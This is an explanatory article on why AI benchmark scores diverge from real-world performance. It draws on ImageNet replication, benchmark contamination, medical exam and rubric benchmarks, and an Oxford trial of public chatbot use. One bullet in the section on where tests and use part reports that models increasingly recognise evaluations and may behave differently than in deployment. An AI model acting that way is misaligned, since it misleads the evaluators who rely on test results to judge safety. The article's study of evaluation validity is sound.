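# Generalisation gaps between benchmark performance and real-world performance of AI models

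## What a benchmark score measures and what it leaves out

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. Most current benchmarks test large language models, which are programs that learn from huge quantities of text and then answer questions or carry out tasks given in ordinary language. Developers quote the scores when they release a model, and companies and governments rely on them when they decide whether a release is safe. Most people who read the scores want to know how the model will perform in deployment, when people use it for real purposes under real conditions.

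The generalisation gap is the difference between a system's score on a test and its performance in the use that the test is meant to represent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an evidence review by an international group of experts, lists this "evaluation gap" among the things that make AI risks hard to manage, and says that automated testing in laboratory conditions often overestimates how useful systems are in practice. A test can also underestimate a system's performance, since it may leave out tools, time or help that the system would have in use.

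### Building a benchmark

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and separated each into a phenomenon (the ability someone wants to measure), a task that represents it, and a metric that scores the answers. In GSM8K, a well-known mathematics benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is answering grade-school word problems, and the metric is whether the final answer exactly matches the reference answer.

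A benchmark cannot include every possible word problem, so its builders take a sample, often from data that is easy to get. Of the benchmarks in the review, 12.3% took all their items from readily accessible datasets, while 17.1% drew at least some items at random. Convenient samples can be unrepresentative. For example, if a benchmark borrows questions from an exam that forbids calculators, the examiners will have picked numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so the score will not predict how well a model handles larger numbers. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

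Builders then discard items that look mislabelled, ambiguous or incomplete. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) describes how this worked for ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that dominated image recognition in the 2010s. Its builders collected candidate images from the web, showed each one to several paid online workers, and kept the images that a convincing majority said matched the label. This is a sensible way to get correct labels, but it also removes the photographs that people find hard to classify.

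Benchmark designers also choose an answer format and a way to grade the answers. In Bean and colleagues' review, 18.5% of the benchmarks used only multiple choice, which is easy to score but seldom resembles real use. For grading, 81.3% used exact matching against a reference answer at least in part, 17.1% used another language model as a judge, and 13.0% used human raters.

Finally, the builder averages the item scores and reports one figure. A score of 90% on 100 randomly drawn questions has a margin of error of about six percentage points either way; on 10,000 questions, the margin shrinks to about 0.6. The builders of only 16.0% of the benchmarks reported uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing models. The margin of error covers only chance variation in which questions were drawn, so it can be small even if the builder drew them from the wrong pool.

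### From "scored 90%" to "will work in use"

The usual justification for trusting a test score is statistical. The score estimates a model's later performance if the test items are a random sample of the cases the model will handle later and nobody has tuned the model to those items. Usually, neither condition holds in deployment. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) argues that a score alone measures at best how a model performs on one evaluation dataset and one concrete learning problem, and that any larger conclusion needs further assumptions.

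Educational testing has long dealt with the same difficulty. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (2023) borrows the psychologist Samuel Messick's principle of validating the inferences people draw from a score rather than the test itself. A high mark on a medical exam might be good evidence that a model can recall textbook facts but poor evidence that it will advise patients well.

For any one such inference, the gap is a subtraction:

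generalisation gap = test score − performance in the target use

The gap is the benchmark score minus the real-world score, so a positive gap means that the test overstated performance and a negative one that it understated it. If a model picks the right level of care in 90% of written cases and 60% of real cases, by the same definition of "right", the gap is 30 percentage points. Both measurements have to be on the same scale, so the 90% could not be compared in this way with a satisfaction rating or minutes saved per consultation. They should also concern the same system, because results from a test of this year's model and a field study of last year's may differ for reasons unrelated to real-world use.

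Different measures of performance are hard to put on a common scale. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analysed a leaderboard with twelve benchmarks. Most reported accuracy, but one subtracted marks for false statements and another used an Elo rating, the system that ranks chess players. Zhu rescaled every benchmark to an average of zero and a variance of one. This works for comparing models' relative standing, but it cannot recover a generalisation gap, because setting every average to zero removes any overall difference between measures.

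### Three kinds of validity

Testing specialists have names for the ways an inference from a test score can fail, and a driving theory test illustrates them. To pass the British test, a learner needs 43 out of 50 on multiple-choice questions and 44 out of 75 on hazard perception, according to the government's page *Theory test*.

Construct validity is how far a test measures the ability it claims to measure. A driving theory test has less of it if learners can score 43 by memorising practice questions instead of knowing the rules of the road. External validity is how far a result holds for people, tasks and settings other than those tested. A learner who knows stopping distances at a desk may misjudge them on a wet road at night. Predictive validity is how well a score forecasts a later result that matters, which for drivers is mainly whether they crash.

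The evidence linking driving tests to crashes is modest. SWOV, the Dutch institute for road safety research, cites a meta-analysis of ten mostly older studies that found no effect on crash risk from adding a theory test to the licensing exam. The evidence for hazard perception tests is somewhat better. Novice drivers' crash risk fell slightly after Britain introduced one, and Australian candidates who passed such a test had fewer crashes than those who failed. The Australian comparison is the most direct evidence of predictive validity because it relates people's results to their own later crashes. The meta-analysis instead measures whether requiring the test makes roads safer, and a test could distinguish good drivers from bad ones without improving either. In the United States, the National Academies' *Predicting High-Risk Drivers* reports that 97% of teenagers pass the driving test within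 two attempts and that nearly a third of new drivers crash within a year. Because almost everyone passes, the exam can hardly identify the drivers who will crash.

Researchers seldom check the validity of AI benchmarks thoroughly. Bean and colleagues found that 53.4% of benchmark papers offered some evidence of construct validity. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), a study of 56 benchmarks, takes the harsher view that few if any have been through proper construct validation. The two are compatible because Bean and colleagues counted fairly light evidence, such as a statement that the tasks come from real work. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) argues that researchers also rarely test predictive validity by checking benchmarks against the deployment outcomes that the scores supposedly represent.

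Checking benchmarks against each other is much easier than checking them against real-world performance, but it can mislead. In Zhu's data, every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.79, and scores on most of the benchmarks helped to predict scores on one that Zhu had held back. Both results relate benchmarks only to other benchmarks, which can agree closely even if they all leave out the same aspects of real-world performance.

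### Where a test and a use part

Between a test question and a good outcome in the world there are several places where the two can come apart.

- A test contains the tasks its builders chose. The rare, tedious or awkward cases that fill much of a working day may be missing.
- A written case usually supplies every fact needed to solve it. In use, someone has to find those facts first, and may leave out the important one.
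- The answer format can help or hinder. A list of options lets a model work by elimination, while a forced choice, which accepts only one of a few listed options, can mark down a reasonable answer that falls between them.
- An automatic grader checks what a program can check. The person who has to live with the work may reject it on other grounds.
- Most benchmarks test a model alone: it receives the full task text directly, with no human user in between. Real users decide what to ask and what to do with the reply, a step that the Oxford trial of chatbots examined with members of the public.
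- Models increasingly recognise some tasks as tests, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and may then behave differently from how they would in deployment.
- A correct answer still has to lead to a good result. The right diagnosis does little for a patient who cannot get the treatment.

Several factors can affect a gap at once, and in opposite directions, so evaluators can't identify the cause from the size of the gap. To find it, they have to change one condition at a time.

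### From photographs to language models

The first computing benchmarks compared machines, and buyers in the 1960s used them to choose a computer. In the 1980s, speech recognition and machine translation researchers funded by DARPA, the US defence research agency, adopted what became known as the common task framework, in which competitors use public training data and a neutral scorer evaluates their results. The tasks were narrow, and doing well on them was close to doing the actual job. ImageNet and its successors kept the framework but had broader aims.

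Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, ran a simple check on a decade of progress. They built a new ImageNet test set of 10,000 photographs, following the original recipe as closely as they could: the same source, uploads from a similar period, and nearly the same instructions to the workers. Then they ran existing models on it. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best model dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%. Yet the ranking of models hardly moved, and a straight line described the relation well:

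new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

Recht and colleagues considered three explanations for the gap: random error, overfitting and differences in the images. Random error was too small, at about one point either way. Overfitting was the popular explanation, because researchers had spent years tuning their models against the same test images. If that were the cause, the later models, which had been tuned the most, should have gained little on the new images. Instead, each point of improvement on the old test went with slightly more than a point on the new one (a slope of 1.11). Recht and colleagues then built two further test sets from the same pool of photographs, using images whose labels more workers had agreed on. All the labels were correct in every version, but average accuracy ranged from 11.8 points below the original to 2.1 points above it, depending on which photographs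 were included.

The 11.8-point drop was still puzzling, because Recht and colleagues had matched that version to the original on worker agreement. Engstrom and colleagues attributed most of the drop to the matching. Only about ten workers had judged each image, so the agreement rates were noisy, and some hard photographs scored high by luck and entered the new test set as if they were easy. When 40 workers judged each image, agreement averaged 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones. After correcting for this noise, Engstrom and colleagues estimated that only 3.6 of the 11.7 points in their version of the comparison remained unexplained.

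Model rankings have held up better than accuracy figures. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, concludes that rankings are the main result that carries over from this kind of benchmark, since accuracy figures do not carry over even between similar datasets. Rankings help an engineer choose between two models, but a hospital deciding whether to use any model at all needs the absolute accuracy figure, which failed to replicate.

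Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, objected to the broader habit of treating a few benchmarks as measures of general ability. Their examples were ImageNet, used as a test of general visual ability, and GLUE, a set of English-language tasks used as a test of general language understanding. GLUE's creators had started from 30 proposals gathered in an informal survey of colleagues and filtered them partly by practical matters such as licensing. In one version of ImageNet, 45% of the photographs came from the United States and about 1% each from China and India. Raji and colleagues argued that more data would not fix this, because any dataset is finite and reflects where it was collected. They also repeated a warning from the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff about averaging across tasks: 80% accuracy might satisfy a botanist sorting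 irises, but someone about to eat a wild mushroom would want 99% or more. They accepted that benchmarks are useful for concrete, well-defined tasks but objected to inferring "general" ability from them, and the success of ImageNet rankings does not answer that objection.

Language models made the problem harder. An image classifier receives a photograph and returns a label, in the test and often in use as well. People hold conversations with language models, give them partly described problems and let them act over many steps, so the test may no longer even take the same form as the use. Benchmarks for these models also tend to average many different tasks. According to the Max Planck essay, adding weak models to such a benchmark can change the order of the top contenders, so the earlier stability of rankings does not carry over.

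Outsiders usually don't know what is in a language model's training data. Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in that data. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) describes how web crawls pick up the benchmark's own files, or blog posts and teaching materials that discuss the questions, how later training sets include similar items, and how some developers add test items on purpose. Paraphrases and translations of test items count too, which makes contamination hard to filter out. Memorised answers raise a model's test score without improving its performance on new cases, which widens the gap between benchmark and real-world performance.

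*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested whether four publicly available base models (models without the later training that turns them into assistants) had memorised benchmark questions. The study gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after the answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out the test questions that came next, in order and with their answers, in one case including the original's spelling mistake. It reproduced 96.3% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming benchmark. When the study marked every leaked item wrong, the model's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.17 to 68.55, and it dropped from first to last of the four. This adjustment is deliberately harsh, since the model might have solved some of those items anyway. DeepSeek's base model lost only 1.5 points under the same rule, so contamination on this scale is not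 universal.

A developer can also inflate a score without a leak, by training on close imitations of a benchmark's tasks. The same study tested two models on 89 programming tasks and on altered versions of them. The success rate of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, fell from 83.8% on the original tasks to 68.0% on the altered ones. This looks like overfitting, but the ImageNet episode suggests first checking whether the altered tasks were also harder.

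## Medical exam questions and what changes when they are altered

MedQA is a standard test of medical knowledge for language models. *What Disease does this Patient Have?* (Jin, Pan and colleagues, 2020) collected its questions from real and mock versions of the exams that doctors must pass to practise in the United States, mainland China and Taiwan. The English part has 12,723 questions. Some ask for a single fact, while others describe a patient in a paragraph and ask for the most likely diagnosis, the best treatment or the next test to order. The English questions originally had five options, but Jin and colleagues deleted one wrong option from each to comply with copyright law, which also made a correct guess more likely.

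The best system in 2020 answered 36.7% of MedQA's English questions correctly, compared with 25% for guessing. Five years later, leading models scored above 90%. In *Medmarks*, Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) tested 61 models on 30 medical benchmarks. The models averaged 78.4% on MedQA, even though many of them were small. The paper describes an older group of medical question sets as mostly saturated, meaning that the best models score too close to the maximum for the tests to separate them.

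Much of the rise is easy to explain. Jin and colleagues had medical experts check a sample of the US questions, and the experts found that 18 textbooks held enough information to answer 88% of them, so training on textbooks and the web already covers most of the facts a model needs. Warner and colleagues also found that larger models usually did better, as did most models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning.

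People read these scores as evidence of medical competence because the exam is used to assess doctors' competence. In 2025 the company OpenEvidence announced that its medical AI had scored 100% on the US licensing exam, and Kucharski notes in *Benchmark bickering* that people widely shared the result as evidence of the product's ability. But a doctor's licence also depends on years of examining patients under supervision, and a model can get the same mark as a human candidate without that training.

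In February 2025, Deborah Raji, Roxana Daneshjou and Emily Alsentzer argued in the journal *NEJM AI* that medical exam benchmarks cannot measure clinical ability and leave out what nurses and other staff know. Raji, who also co-wrote the 2021 critique of "general" benchmarks, told Science News that optimism based on exam scores was "now translating into deployments". She thinks exams are popular mainly because they are the easiest medical tests to obtain. The Science News article, *Medical AI tools are growing, but are they being tested properly?*, cites a review which found that only 5% of studies evaluating language models in health care used real patient data.

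MedQA has problems even as an exam. *Evaluating LLMs in Medicine* (Alwakeel, Nagori and colleagues, 2025) points out that only 300 of the English questions come from the exam company's practice material. The rest come from commercial websites, with no information about who wrote them or how they were checked. One example in the original MedQA paper had a medically wrong answer that the dataset's creators had not noticed.

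### What the question writer has already done

Here is an invented question in the same style:

> A 41-year-old man comes to the emergency department in January with headache, nausea and dizziness that have come and gone for four days. He feels better at work and worse in the evening. His wife has had headaches too. Last week they started using an old gas heater. His temperature and neurological examination are normal, and a fingertip sensor shows an oxygen saturation of 99%. Which test is most likely to establish the diagnosis? (A) CT scan of the head (B) Lumbar puncture (C) Blood carboxyhaemoglobin level (D) Influenza swab

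The answer is C. The heater is giving off carbon monoxide, which binds to haemoglobin in the blood, and an ordinary fingertip sensor reads the result as haemoglobin carrying oxygen.

A real patient would more likely say that he keeps getting headaches and wonders if it is stress. He has no reason to mention the heater, and he may not know that his wife's headaches matter. Someone has to ask who else at home is ill and whether the symptoms change depending on where he is, while also hearing about his bad knee and his blood pressure tablets. In the exam question, the interview and physical examination are already done. The question writer has left out the knee, kept the details that point to the answer and written the examination findings in medical language.

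The answer options also help. Option C would remind a doctor of carbon monoxide if they had not thought of it, and they could then reread the case and see that everything fits. Because one of the four tests must be right, a candidate can also find the answer by ruling out the other three.

### Changing the options, the pictures and the format

If a model has worked out that a patient has carbon monoxide poisoning, it should still answer correctly when the correct option is removed. *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bedi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 100 MedQA questions by replacing the correct option with "None of the other answers". A clinician then checked whether the new option was correct in each question, which left 68 questions.

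All six models tested scored lower on the altered questions than on the originals. The two reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, lost the least. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 92.6% to 83.8% and OpenAI's o3-mini from 95.6% to 79.4%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet dropped 26 points, Gemini 2.0 Flash 34, GPT-4o 37 and Llama 3.3 70B 38, which left Llama at 42.6%. The sample is small, so the exact sizes of these drops are uncertain. DeepSeek-R1's drop amounts to six questions, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3 to 19 points.

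In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Microsoft researchers Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested six models on questions from two medical journals, *NEJM* and *JAMA*, that come with an image, such as an X-ray or a photograph of a rash. They then removed the images. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 80.9% to 67.6% on the *NEJM* questions but only from 86.6% to 82.9% on the *JAMA* ones, mostly because many of the *JAMA* questions can be answered from the text alone.

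For a stricter test, Gu and colleagues picked 175 *NEJM* questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the picture. Each had five options, so guessing should score 20%. GPT-5 scored 66.3% with the pictures and 37.7% without them. GPT-4o scored 3.4% without them, the lowest result in the test, because it usually took the sensible option of declining to answer.

Models relied heavily on the wrong options to answer questions without the pictures. When Gu and colleagues replaced those options one by one with irrelevant answers from other questions, GPT-5's score without pictures fell to 20%, the same as guessing. The researchers suggest that models had learned which answers tend to go with which questions, perhaps from copies of the questions online. With the pictures, the same replacements raised GPT-5's score from 66.3% to 90.9%, since irrelevant answers are easy to rule out.

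Gu and colleagues also replaced the image in 40 questions with one that made a different option correct. GPT-5's score fell from 83.3% to 51.7%. The model seems to have linked questions to particular answers and paid too little attention to the images, although the researchers accept that some of the new images may have been harder to read.

The experiment in *An evaluation framework for clinical use of large language models* (Johri, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) was the closest to a consultation because it turned written cases into conversations. It used 2,000 cases, 1,800 of them from MedQA. One AI model received the full case and played the patient, answering questions in everyday language. The model under test interviewed this simulated patient and then gave a diagnosis, which a third model compared with the right answer. In the carbon monoxide case, the tested model would learn about the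 heater only if its questions elicited that detail.

Intermediate versions of the test help to locate the loss. In one, the model got only the patient's opening description. In another, it got a summary of everything its own interview had uncovered. The results for GPT-4 were as follows.

| What GPT-4 received | With four options | Without options |
|---|---|---|
| Full written case | 82.0% | 48.6% |
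| Summary of its interview | 66.9% | 27.2% |
| The interview itself | 62.7% | 26.4% |
| Patient's opening description only | 52.0% | 13.3% |

With the answer options listed, GPT-4 scored 19.3 points lower when it worked from the interview instead of the written case. It already scored about 15 points lower with a summary of the interview, so most of the loss came from facts that did not come up in the interview or that the patient's everyday wording made less clear. The other four points were lost because the facts were scattered over many turns. Removing the options caused a larger drop of 33.4 points, even when GPT-4 had the full case. Three weaker models also did worse, both in conversation and when the options were removed.

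An AI patient has the complete case and answers every question patiently, while real patients forget things and misunderstand questions, so the simulation could underestimate the loss. GPT-4 is also several generations old.

Tests on real hospital records had already produced similar results with even older models. *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models* (Hager, Jungmann and colleagues, 2024) used the records of 2,400 emergency patients with abdominal pain, each of whom had one of four conditions, such as appendicitis. Data rules barred the researchers from sending the records to OpenAI or Google, so they tested Llama 2 and models derived from it. On 80 patients, with all the information supplied, the models scored 16 to 25 points below four hospital doctors. When the models had to request examinations and tests themselves, they lost another 11 to 13 points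 across the full set. Even asking for the "main diagnosis" instead of the "final diagnosis" cut one model's accuracy on gallbladder inflammation by 10.6 points. These models' results are now mostly of historical interest, but the study's design is still useful because the doctors and models diagnosed the same patients from the same information.

### Pattern matching or a harder exam

Bedi and colleagues' change to the questions also changes the task, so even a model that truly reasons might score differently on the two versions. They argue that it should score the same because the medicine is untouched. A candidate can answer the original question by comparing four options and choosing the best. In the altered version, the candidate has to reject three options outright and trust that something better exists. That works in the carbon monoxide question because none of the remaining tests would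 establish the diagnosis. But if the question had asked for "the best next step", some doctors would defend a CT scan for a man with four days of headaches. The clinician who checked the 100 altered questions removed 32 of them, which suggests that the change can easily spoil a question.

No doctors took both versions of the exam in this study, so it is unclear how much harder the altered version is. If doctors also lost nine points, the added difficulty would be enough to explain DeepSeek-R1's drop, just as harder photographs explained much of the ImageNet drop.

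Difficulty can't easily explain the larger drops, however. DeepSeek-R1 answered 57 of the 68 altered questions correctly, so most of them were answerable. GPT-4o fell from 58 correct answers on the original questions to 33 on the altered ones. It seems to have relied heavily on seeing a familiar answer in the list. Whether this is pattern matching or just weaker reasoning is partly a question of terminology, but either way, its original score of 85% overstated how well it could do without a familiar answer to choose.

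The missing-picture experiment avoids the difficulty problem because it tests whether a model succeeds when it should fail, and making a question harder cannot raise a score above chance. Doctors might also beat 20% without the pictures, for example by ruling out rare diseases, but Gu and colleagues did not test that. Still, their result shows that part of a score on picture questions can come from something other than reading the picture.

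Only Hager and colleagues compared the models' diagnoses with doctors'. In the conversation study, medical experts reviewed a sample of the dialogues and the automatic grading. That review tests whether the simulation is sound, but it doesn't measure how many cases a doctor would have solved under the same conditions. A doctor who had to make each diagnosis from a short text chat, without answer options or a physical examination, would surely miss some too.

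### Whether newer models still lose points

The drops have probably shrunk, at least for changes to the answer format. In 2025, the two reasoning models in Bedi and colleagues' experiment had the smallest drops, and leading models since then have mostly been reasoning models.

Warner and colleagues shuffled the answer order on almost all their multiple-choice benchmarks. This tended to affect smaller models more, but some leading models also changed their answers. One of the benchmarks was M-ARC, a small set of questions from *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025). Grok 4's best and worst runs on M-ARC were 11 points apart with shuffled options and 2 points apart when the order stayed the same. For GPT-5.1 the figures were 5 and 3, so most of its variation was ordinary randomness between runs.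 Adding a fifth, wrong option to another benchmark also lowered smaller models' scores more than larger models' scores.

Altering a case description can still cause models to make mistakes. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) tested GPT-5, DeepSeek, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max on altered case descriptions. When the descriptions contained contradictions, GPT-5 abandoned a correct judgement in 5 of 40 cases where the other three models kept theirs. All four handled the alterations equally well on a test of recognising the most urgent problem. In *Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (November 2026), Prem, Kuppa and colleagues still describe models as strong on multiple-choice board exams and weaker at complex medical reasoning. They propose a benchmark that researchers can regenerate, so that models can't simply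 memorise it.

These studies changed different things from the 2025 experiments, so the two sets of drops are not directly comparable. They support the narrower conclusion that moving or adding an answer option now makes little difference to most of the best models. They provide much less evidence about whether a current model would ask the man about his heater.

### Grading conversations instead of exam answers

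OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025, uses 5,000 health conversations instead of multiple-choice questions. For each conversation, doctors wrote a rubric listing what a good reply should or should not do. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which introduces a similar Chinese benchmark, reports that HealthBench involved 262 doctors and contains 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation.

*Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) sets out the scoring. Each criterion carries between −10 and 10 points, never zero. The model under test reads the conversation and answers its last message. Another language model then decides, criterion by criterion, whether the reply meets it, and the score is:

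conversation score = points for all criteria met ÷ total of the positive points available

Suppose the man with the headaches writes to a chatbot, and the rubric gives 10 points for telling him to leave the house and get urgent help, 7 for asking whether anyone else at home is ill, 3 for plain language and −8 for suggesting that he wait and see. A plainly worded reply that tells him to leave and get urgent help but doesn't ask whether anyone else is ill gets 13 out of 20, or 65%. If it also says he could wait until tomorrow, it gets 5 out of 20, or 25%. The benchmark score is the equally weighted average over all conversations, with a negative average raised to zero.

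Grading written answers with a rubric fixes several problems with exams. The model has no options to choose from, it can earn partial credit, and it loses points for dangerous advice even if the rest of the answer is right. The rubric can also reward a model for asking for a missing fact, which no MedQA question does.

Grading is less certain than with multiple choice. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, OpenAI found that its grader, GPT-4.1, agreed with doctors about as often as doctors agreed with each other. But *A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models* (2026) cites an emergency medicine benchmark in which doctors gave exactly the same score for the final diagnosis only 52.6% of the time. That benchmark used a different task, so the figure does not apply directly, but it shows that matching the rate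 at which doctors agree with each other can be a modest standard for a grader.

HealthBench Professional, a later version, covers the work of clinicians. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that about a third of it comes from red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke mistakes, and that hard cases are more common in it than in ordinary use. In spring 2026, GPT-5.4 scored 48.1 on its own and 59.0 in ChatGPT for Clinicians. Doctors' replies, written with unlimited time and web access, scored 43.7.

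By September the best published scores were a little higher. The AI software company Vellum listed length-adjusted scores of 63.4 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 60.9 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 60.5 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The Astra score may be wrong, because OpenAI corrected the HealthBench values in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 22 September after finding a misconfigured evaluation. The small difference between Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also means little, because OpenAI's and Anthropic's scores are not comparable, according to LLM Reference's *HealthBench Professional* page.

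The doctors had unlimited time but scored only 43.7, probably because a doctor's reply can be adequate and still leave out many points on another doctor's list, while a chatbot tends to be thorough. The scores should therefore be read cautiously as percentages of good care. The benchmark also deliberately includes an excess of hard cases, which lowers scores, so it could understate how well models handle everyday questions.

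In OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), a panel of doctors rated answers from GPT-5.5 Instant, the model available to free users, above answers written by other doctors, across 3,500 reviewed responses. This comparison is better evidence than the rubric score alone because it doesn't depend on an automatic grader. However, OpenAI was evaluating its own model, and the comparison covered only written replies.

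A HealthBench conversation is also fixed in advance. A model can earn points for asking about the man's wife, but he never answers, so the test can't measure whether the model would use his answer well. *Linking Knowledge to Care* (2026) turned part of HealthBench into a separate benchmark that tests whether a model asks useful follow-up questions.

Other successors change the patients or the scoring. *MedRealMM* (2026) uses real online consultations in China, including the pictures patients sent. Its rubrics limit the length of replies because the consultation platform also limits doctors' replies. *ClinConsensus* gives each of its 2,500 Chinese cases 30 criteria and awards nothing to a reply that meets too few of them, so a model can't get credit for minor points while missing most of what matters.

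Rubrics can also become training material. *Rubrics as Privileged Information for Open-Ended Generation* (2026) trained models on 2,000 HealthBench conversations with their rubrics and tested them on 2,500 others. Keeping the two sets apart prevents simple memorisation, but the models still learn what this particular group of doctors tends to reward. If many developers train this way, HealthBench scores could rise faster than the quality of advice, much as exam scores did.

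The closest OpenAI's account comes to deployment evidence is automatic monitoring of real health conversations in ChatGPT. The share of replies with at least one suspected factual error fell by 71% in two months, but the company did not publish the starting rate. The monitoring covers only ChatGPT's replies, so it doesn't show what users did after reading them.

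## The Oxford trial of members of the public using chatbots

In 2024, a team led from the University of Oxford tested whether chatbots help people make better decisions about their health. The team gave invented medical problems to 1,298 adults in the UK and let most of them ask a chatbot for help. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports that people with a chatbot chose the right level of care no more often than people without one, and were worse at working out what might be wrong. But when the researchers gave the cases directly to the same chatbots, they named a relevant condition almost every time.

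Andrew Bean, the lead author, also led the review of 445 benchmarks. According to The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), the senior author, Adam Mahdi, had suspected that clean, straightforward medical questions were a poor proxy for real use.

### Ten scenarios and two questions

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios in which someone at home has to decide whether to get medical help, and from whom. They drew on UK clinical guidance and chose common conditions whose symptoms people can describe without medical vocabulary. One scenario casts the participant as a 20-year-old student who suddenly gets a very severe headache at the cinema on a Friday night. It also describes his degree course, his habits and his medical history. Every scenario contained more information than participants needed, so they had to work out which facts mattered.

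For each scenario, participants chose which healthcare service they needed from five options: self-care, a routine appointment with a GP (a family doctor), urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department or an ambulance. They also named, in their own words, all the medical conditions they considered relevant to that choice.

The three doctors set the correct level of care for each scenario, revising the scenario until they agreed unanimously. To determine which conditions would count as correct, four other doctors read the scenarios without knowing the intended answers and listed what might be wrong, and the researchers pooled their lists. For the student's headache, the pooled list included subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain), meningitis and cluster headache. An answer counted as correct if it named at least one condition on the list, even if it was misspelled or the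 answer also included wrong conditions.

The researchers recruited participants through Prolific, an online platform for paid studies, and paid them £2.25 each. They randomly assigned participants to four groups, each demographically similar to the UK population. Three groups each used a different chatbot: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+, which searches the internet before it answers. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most used a search engine or a website they trusted, often the National Health Service (NHS) website. Each participant worked through up to two scenarios, and the researchers collected 600 responses from each group between August and October 2024.

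Bean and colleagues registered their plan for the human experiment in advance, which limited their freedom to choose a flattering analysis afterwards. They added the tests of the models alone later. A technical fault stopped the chatbots from replying to 98 participants, whom the researchers replaced, and another 101 people dropped out partway through the main study. The dropouts were spread fairly evenly across the four groups, so they are unlikely to explain the results.

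The generalisation gap is unusually easy to calculate in this trial because the models alone and the people using them answered the same two questions about the same scenarios. The researchers scored both against the same answer key.

### From the model's answer to the user's answer

To test the models alone, the researchers gave each one the full text of a scenario and the same questions the participants had to answer, 60 times per scenario. On average, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of responses. Participants using those models named one in under 34.5% of their responses, a gap of at least 60 percentage points.

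The researchers also searched the conversations to see how often the chatbot had mentioned a relevant condition. This splits the gap into two parts.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentioned one in conversation | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| User named one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

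With GPT-4o, for example, the model alone would name a relevant condition in about 95 of 100 attempts. In 100 conversations with participants, it mentioned one in about 66. Of 100 final answers from those participants, at most 34 or so contained one. So the conversations did about 69% as well as the model alone, and the final answers did at most 53% as well as the conversations:

94.7% × 0.69 × 0.53 ≈ 35%

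These ratios compare group totals, so they could count participants who named a relevant condition that GPT-4o never mentioned, perhaps because a relative once had gallstones. If 5 of the 34 did so, only 29 of the 66 people who saw a useful suggestion (44%) included it in their final answer. The 53% is therefore an upper limit on how often a useful suggestion reached the final answer.

Good suggestions got lost partly because they came mixed with poor ones. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were on the doctors' list. Participants then named an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were on the list. Someone who picked at random from the chatbots' suggestions would have been right about 34% of the time, so participants were only slightly better than chance at telling good suggestions from bad.

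Command R+ did worst of the three models on its own but mentioned a relevant condition in the largest share of conversations. Yet its users named the fewest relevant conditions on average. Some of these differences are small enough to be due to chance, but they are still a reason to doubt that the model that does best in a direct test will also be the best to give to the public.

The control group did better than all three chatbot groups. heise's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?* puts the control group's success rate at 47%. The odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high in the control group as among chatbot users, and controls were also more likely to name one of the dangerous conditions that the doctors had flagged. Unlike the 60-point gap, this comparison shows how people would have done without a chatbot. By that measure, using one lowered their success rate by around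 12 points or more.

### Choosing the level of care

In Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*, Mahdi sums up the results: "AI has the medical knowledge, but people struggle to get useful advice from it". This fits the results for diagnosis well, but those for choice of care less well, because the models were not very good at choosing care on their own.

Given the full scenario, GPT-4o chose the right level of care 64.7% of the time, Command R+ 55.5% and Llama 3 48.8%, for an average of 56.3%. Guessing would score 20%. People using the chatbots were right in under 44.2% of cases. On their own, the models fell about 44 points short of a perfect score, and people using them scored roughly 12 points lower still. For Llama 3, the difference between the model alone and people using it was small enough to be due to chance.

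All four groups chose the right level of care about 43% of the time, so the trial detected no effect of the chatbots on this choice. On their project page, Bean and colleagues conclude that people are "better off using online searches or their own judgment". The trial supports this for naming conditions, but not for choosing the level of care.

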